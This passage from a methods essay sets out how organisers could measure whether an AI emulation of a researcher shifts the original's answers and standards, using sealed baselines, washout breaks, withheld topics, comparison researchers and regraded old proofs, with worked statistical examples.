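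Sealing answers still takes time. The organisers can reduce it by sealing answers to only a random sample of the questions, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the match rate. If the true rate is 70%, an estimate from 50 sealed answers will usually be within about 13 percentage points of it. Getting within about 6 points takes 200 answers, or 400 hours if each answer takes two hours. Yes-or-no questions with a sentence of explanation are much quicker to answer, but two people can both answer "no" for quite different reasons.

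Sealing also does not address carry-over. To detect a rise like the earlier one from 30% to 38%, the organisers need an answer recorded before the first exposure.

### Work from before the first round

A frozen baseline starts with the original's dated drafts, notes, e-mails and reviews of other people's papers. The organisers can also ask the original to give sealed answers to a few hundred questions, write some long answers without AI, and mark a set of proofs and research plans. The long answers record the original's wording, the marks record their standards, and the notes can show that an idea was already theirs.

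The engineers will want most of the archive as training data, so the organisers have to hold some of it back, perhaps everything from the last six months. Even then, the rest of the archive may contain the held-back answers. Park and colleagues checked 200 of their interview transcripts for answers to the survey questions they used for testing. The transcripts stated the person's answer to 10.5% of the questions, and stated or implied it for 41.4%. A researcher's archive probably contains more repetition, since people explain the same idea in an e-mail, a talk and a paper. An emulation can therefore do well on old questions by reproducing answers from the archive, which is little evidence about how it will handle new ones.

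The baseline also goes out of date. Two years later, some of its questions may have become trivial, and others may concern systems that nobody uses any more. It may contain nothing about the problems people now want the emulation for. A low match with the old answers may then mean only that the field has changed.

Other AI systems may have influenced the baseline before the project began. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which as many as 40% of crowdworkers used language models for a summarising task. Welzel and Vincent told their participants not to use outside models, but still had to exclude 7 of the 54 for using outside tools. A researcher has less reason to use a model than somebody paid by the task, but the researcher's recent papers may already contain AI phrasing. The simplest remedy is for the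 researcher to write the baseline answers offline.

Finally, a baseline becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the engineers build 30 versions of the emulation and keep the one that scores best on the same 100 questions, part of its lead will be luck on those questions. The organisers can limit this by dividing the questions into batches and using each batch only once.

### Breaks between rounds

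Some of the emulation's influence may fade if the original stops reading it for a while. Medical researchers use a similar break, called a *washout*, in *crossover trials*, where each patient receives two treatments in random order and serves as their own control. The washout gives the first treatment time to wear off, so its effect is less likely to carry over into the second period. Patients may also change over time whatever treatment they receive, which is a separate problem called a *period effect*.

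*Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that a patient who takes the placebo first and the drug second is unlikely to have a carry-over problem. A patient who takes the drug first may still feel its effects during the placebo period, which makes the placebo seem to work. Similarly, organisers can get a clean measurement of the original before any review, but answers they collect during a later pause may still reflect what the original has read. Measuring before review avoids carry-over but not the period effect, because the original has lived through another year by the second measurement.

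A break cannot return the original to where they started if the change is lasting. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, advise using crossover trials for temporary effects on stable conditions such as asthma, not for treatments with permanent effects, such as vaccines. A valid counterexample is more like a vaccine, because the original will not forget after a month that yes-or-no answers can carry a message.

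A break can still help the organisers separate temporary influence from absorption. Suppose a review round raises the original's estimate from 30% to 38%. Five points of the rise are temporary and halve every week, and the other three are lasting. The estimate falls to 35.5% after one week, about 34.3% after two and 33.3% after four, then stays close to 33%. If every round adds five temporary points, weekly rounds would eventually leave about five of these points just before each new round, while rounds four weeks apart would leave only about a third of a point.

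These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, a paper on single-person trials, suggests basing the length of a washout on scientific facts such as a drug's half-life, and says researchers should justify any claim that nothing has carried over. Influence from reading has no known half-life. In the experiments on wording, effects lasted 12 hours or until the next day, and people were still confusing their own ideas with other people's after a week.

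Researchers who can't stop a treatment sometimes ignore the first measurements after each switch. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* notes that this relies on untestable assumptions about how long the carry-over lasts, and that carry-over is hard to estimate from one person who switches only a few times. An emulation project may have the same difficulty, because it usually has only one original.

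Organisers could at least fix the length of the breaks in advance and ask comparable questions after one, two and four weeks. Many medical trials do less. *The Use and Reporting of the Cross-Over Study Design in Clinical Trials* reviewed 218 crossover trials and found that 27% used a washout (a break between treatments), 13% did not, and 55% did not mention one.

### Topics the original never reviews

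The organisers can estimate the effect of review within one person by withholding some topics from it. The emulation answers questions on every topic, but the original sees and reviews its answers on only half the topics, chosen at random. After a year, the original seals new answers on every topic. If the emulation's agreement with the original has risen by 12 points on the reviewed topics and by 4 points on the withheld ones, the 8-point difference is an estimate of the review's effect. The original's age, mood and general reading are the same for both sets of topics, so they can't easily explain the difference.

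The same comparison works for prose. Organisers could compare the original's new writing on withheld topics with AI answers the original has never read, as Welzel and Vincent did with their unassisted responses.

The organisers should choose whole topics at random rather than single questions, because an argument about one question often affects the next. This makes the evidence weaker than the number of questions suggests. Higgins and colleagues describe the same problem in trials that assign whole schools or clinics to a treatment. Patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other, so 100 patients from a few clinics are less informative than 100 unrelated patients. To correct for this, researchers divide the number of patients by the *design effect*:

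design effect = 1 + (M − 1) × ICC

M is the average size of a group. ICC, the intracluster correlation coefficient, measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 if they are no more alike than members of different groups to 1 if they are identical. For 100 questions split evenly across ten topics, an ICC of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1.45, so the questions provide about as much information as 69 independent ones. Higgins and colleagues consider values below 0.05 typical for health trials, but one researcher's answers on one topic are probably much more alike. With an ICC of 0.3, the 100 questions would provide only as much information as about 27 independent ones.

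Comparing reviewed topics with withheld ones can reveal only changes that are confined to the reviewed topics. If the original researcher has become more hopeful about AI safety in general, more tolerant of skipped steps or more likely to use the word "plausibly", their answers on the withheld topics will change too, and the comparison will underestimate the influence of the review.

The people running the project will eventually want the original to check the emulation on every topic, which makes it harder to keep a baseline. They could open the topics to review one at a time, in random order. Medical researchers call this a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every group starts without the treatment and all have it by the end. If a topic opens in the tenth month, the original will have answered questions on it until then without seeing the emulation's work, so part of the baseline stays fairly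 fresh. But Higgins and colleagues point out that more groups have the treatment later in such a trial, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the treatment. The organisers should therefore compare open and closed topics in the same month, rather than open topics in December with closed ones in January.

### A hundred questions, a year apart

Suppose the original answers 100 yes-or-no questions before they first encounter the emulation, and the emulation gives the same answer on 70. A year later, the original answers the questions again without seeing either set of earlier answers, and 20 of their answers have changed. Fifteen of the changed answers now match the emulation's and five no longer do, so agreement rises from 70 to 80. The emulation's answers have not changed, so the whole increase comes from changes in the original's answers.

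If the answers changed by chance, and all 100 were equally likely to change, only about 30% of the changes would go toward the emulation, because the researcher and the emulation disagreed on only 30 questions. Of 20 changes, about six would create agreement and 14 would remove it, so the score would fall to about 62. If each change had a 30% chance of going toward the emulation, the probability that 15 or more of the 20 would do so is about 4 in 100,000.

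That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because some of a person's answers change more easily than others. The original may be certain about most of the questions and waver on the rest. If they answer "yes" to a question with probability p each time, they will go from "yes" to "no" with probability p × (1 − p), and from "no" to "yes" with the same probability. On average, half of these changes will go toward the emulation's answer, whatever it was. Under this assumption, 15 or more of 20 changes would go toward the emulation about 2% of the time.

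This is still fairly good evidence of a real shift if the 20 changes are independent. If the original dropped one belief and six answers depended on it, those six should count as little more than one change.

Even a real shift in the researcher's views may not come from the emulation. Suppose a new paper shows that a popular way of monitoring AI systems fails. The emulation's answers had been skeptical of the method from the start, because many people in the field were. The researcher reads the paper and changes eight answers, all toward the emulation's, but would have made the same changes if the emulation had never existed.

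A *comparison researcher* can help separate these explanations. This person works in the same field, answers the same 100 questions at the same two times, and grades text on unrelated subjects for as many hours as the original researcher spends grading. Suppose their first answers also matched the emulation's on 70 questions. Here are two possible results a year later.

| | Changes toward the emulation | Changes away from it | Agreement after a year |
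|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Comparison researcher, if new evidence changed many people's minds | 14 | 6 | 78 |
| Comparison researcher, if it did not | 8 | 9 | 69 |

In the first case, most of the original's shift would probably have happened anyway. In the second, the original moved 11 points further toward the emulation than the comparison researcher did, so a paper that both could read is a less likely explanation. Still, if both people's changes were equally likely to go in either direction, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 5% of the time. The comparison researcher might also have missed the paper or disagreed with it. Several comparison researchers would be much better than one.

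A project with ten emulated researchers would already have other emulations to compare each person against. Each researcher would review only their own emulation, and all ten would answer the same questions. The organisers could then check whether each person had moved further toward their own emulation than toward the other nine. Shared evidence would tend to move people toward whichever emulations had the right answer, including other people's.

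If the comparison researcher grades text from the same underlying model as the emulation, both researchers may pick up that model's habits, and comparing them will show only the influence specific to the emulation. If the comparison researcher grades text written by people, the comparison will also include the underlying model's influence.

### Three agreements to report together

The example produces three figures, and a project should report all of them:

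- the emulation with the past original: 70
- the emulation with the present original: 80
- the present original with the past original: 80

A project that reports only the second figure can't show who changed. In each of the three invented projects below, the emulation first matched the original on 70 of 100 questions and now matches the present original on 80. The table uses the emulation's latest answers.

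| What happened | Emulation with past original | Emulation with present original | Present original with past original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original moved toward the other | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| The emulation improved, and the original wavered | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Both moved away from the original's first answers | 50 | 80 | 60 |

With yes-or-no questions, anyone can work out the direction of the original's changes from these figures. Out of 100 questions, let B be the emulation's matches with the past original, P its matches with the present original, and R the number of answers the original repeated:

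changes toward the emulation = (100 − R + P − B) / 2

changes away from it = (100 − R − P + B) / 2

The first project gives 15 and 5, the second gives 10 and 10, and the third gives 35 and 5. The formulas can't show why the original changed.

The ratio of a simulation's accuracy to the person's own consistency cannot replace these three figures. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building simulations of about 2,000 people, found that people's repeated answers matched their earlier ones with an average accuracy of 81.7% over 17 tasks, with partial credit for close numerical answers. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), the basic simulations built from this dataset reach 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the human figure.

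This ratio is reasonable if the people have never seen their simulations. In an emulation project, exposure can distort both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose that without any review, the original would have changed ten answers in a year, five toward the emulation's answers and five away from them. The emulation would still match 70 of the original's current answers, the original would repeat 90 of their earlier ones, and the ratio would be 70/90, or 78%. If review moves ten more answers toward the emulation, the ratio becomes 80/80, or 100%. The emulation now appears to predict the original as well as the original predicts themselves, though none of its answers have changed.

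The organisers should ask the baseline questions twice before the first review round to learn how much the answers ordinarily change. They can't take this figure from another study because it depends heavily on the type of question. In the study by Park and colleagues, the same 200 people repeated 80% of their survey answers, but only 58% of their answers on a personality questionnaire and 53% of their choices in games played for money.

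People may also repeat an answer because they remember it, which hides change. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) repeated a 13-item questionnaire after one week with one group and two weeks with another, partly to limit this effect. A researcher might remember a striking question about their own field for years. The organisers can test for this by choosing half of the questions at random and asking them only at the end of the year. If the original then agrees with the emulation on 80% of the repeated questions and 86% of the fresh ones, remembered answers have probably hidden some change. But confirming a difference that small would take several hundred questions in each half.

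### Old work under new labels

None of these agreements would reveal a change in the original's standards. To check for response shift, the organisers can ask the original to regrade some old work. They take a random sample of the proofs the original marked in the first round, relabel them, format them like current work, and mix them into a later round.

Suppose 30 of the emulation's proofs averaged 4.2 out of 10 in the first round, and its new proofs average 7.0 a year later. The original now marks the 30 old proofs again and gives them an average of 5.8. The old proofs have not changed, so 1.6 points of the apparent 2.8-point gain come from a change in the original's marking. The other 1.2 points are a better estimate of how much the emulation has improved.

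The same sample should include old proofs by people. If their average mark has risen only from 6.0 to 6.2, the original has grown used to something in the emulation's proofs rather than become much more lenient in general. Marking each part of a research plan separately would also show whether the original now gives some parts more weight than before.

The sample has to be random. If the organisers picked only proofs with unusually low marks, some of those marks would have been low by chance, and the second marks would tend to be higher even if the original's standards had stayed the same. Subtracting the 1.6 points works only if the original has become more lenient by the same amount toward weak and strong proofs, which may not be true near the top of the scale.

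An original who recognises an old proof may repeat the old mark, like the developer who graded outputs to stay consistent. Organisers can ask the original after each proof whether it seemed familiar, and analyse the familiar ones separately. Changing the notation would make proofs harder to recognise, but it might also change how easy they are to follow.

### Colleagues who have not read the emulation

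A few colleagues who know the original's work well can serve as an outside check. Before the first round, the organisers ask them to predict the original's sealed answers, which shows how well each colleague knows the original. A year later, the colleagues predict the original's new answers. A colleague's predictions might match 75 of 100 answers the first time and 60 the second. If the original now gives the emulation's answer on most of the newly missed questions, the organisers have good reason to look closely at those questions. Colleagues can also read undated memos from before and after the review and say which ones seem out of character.

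Colleagues know the original researcher mainly from conversations and writing, so they may mistake the researcher's recent, unpublished thinking for the emulation's influence. They can also lose their independence if the researcher mentions the emulation's conjecture over lunch or somebody circulates one of its memos. Higgins and colleagues call this kind of leak *contamination*, and give the example of a trial that trains only some of the clinicians in a clinic. Such trials usually avoid this by assigning whole clinics, and an emulation project could likewise choose colleagues at other institutions. Those colleagues should still keep a record of what they read, because they may come across the emulation's work without knowing its source.

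Colleagues' answers might also help detect an original who has stopped thinking independently. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to find workers who copy their labels from a language model, without needing to know the right labels. The method compares only questions to which a model gives the same answer, and checks whether two people's answers match more often on the same question than on different ones.

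Among the questions to which the emulation answers "yes", the original and a colleague might each answer "yes" to 60% and agree with each other on 80%. If we paired the original's answer to one question with the colleague's answer to another, the answers would agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The score is the difference, 28 points, which reflects thinking that the two people share and the emulation lacks. If the original had copied the emulation and answered "yes" every time, the original's answers would agree with the colleague's 60% of the time however we paired the questions, and the score would be zero.

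Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five common language models, then simulated cheating workers. The method worked well for workers who thought about some questions and copied or guessed the rest. Its basis is much weaker for workers who form their own opinion and then mix it with the model's, for instance by answering "yes" if either they or the model favours it. They conclude that detecting this may require checking many answers against the truth. An original who is half persuaded by the emulation is closer to this second kind of worker, though they don't intend to cheat. The method might therefore detect an original who approves everything, but finding a partial shift would still require answers sealed before the review.

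### What has to come first

Suppose the baseline consists of 100 short questions, each asked twice and taking five minutes each time, ten long answers at two hours each, and 30 proofs at 15 minutes each. The original would spend about 44 hours on it before the first round. That is a lot for someone whose time is scarce enough to justify an emulation, but little compared with a year of weekly reviews.

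If time is short, the organisers should begin with the baseline answers, the random choice of topics to withhold, and the comparison researcher's first answers, because they can't add these later. They can introduce breaks, recruit colleagues and relabel old proofs after the reviews have started, as long as they have kept the proofs and the marks.

A project that started without a baseline can still collect sealed answers from the original on topics the original has not yet reviewed, then open those topics for review in random order. It can measure any change from that day on. It has to rely on surviving dated work to establish what the original thought earlier, since the original's memory is a poor substitute.
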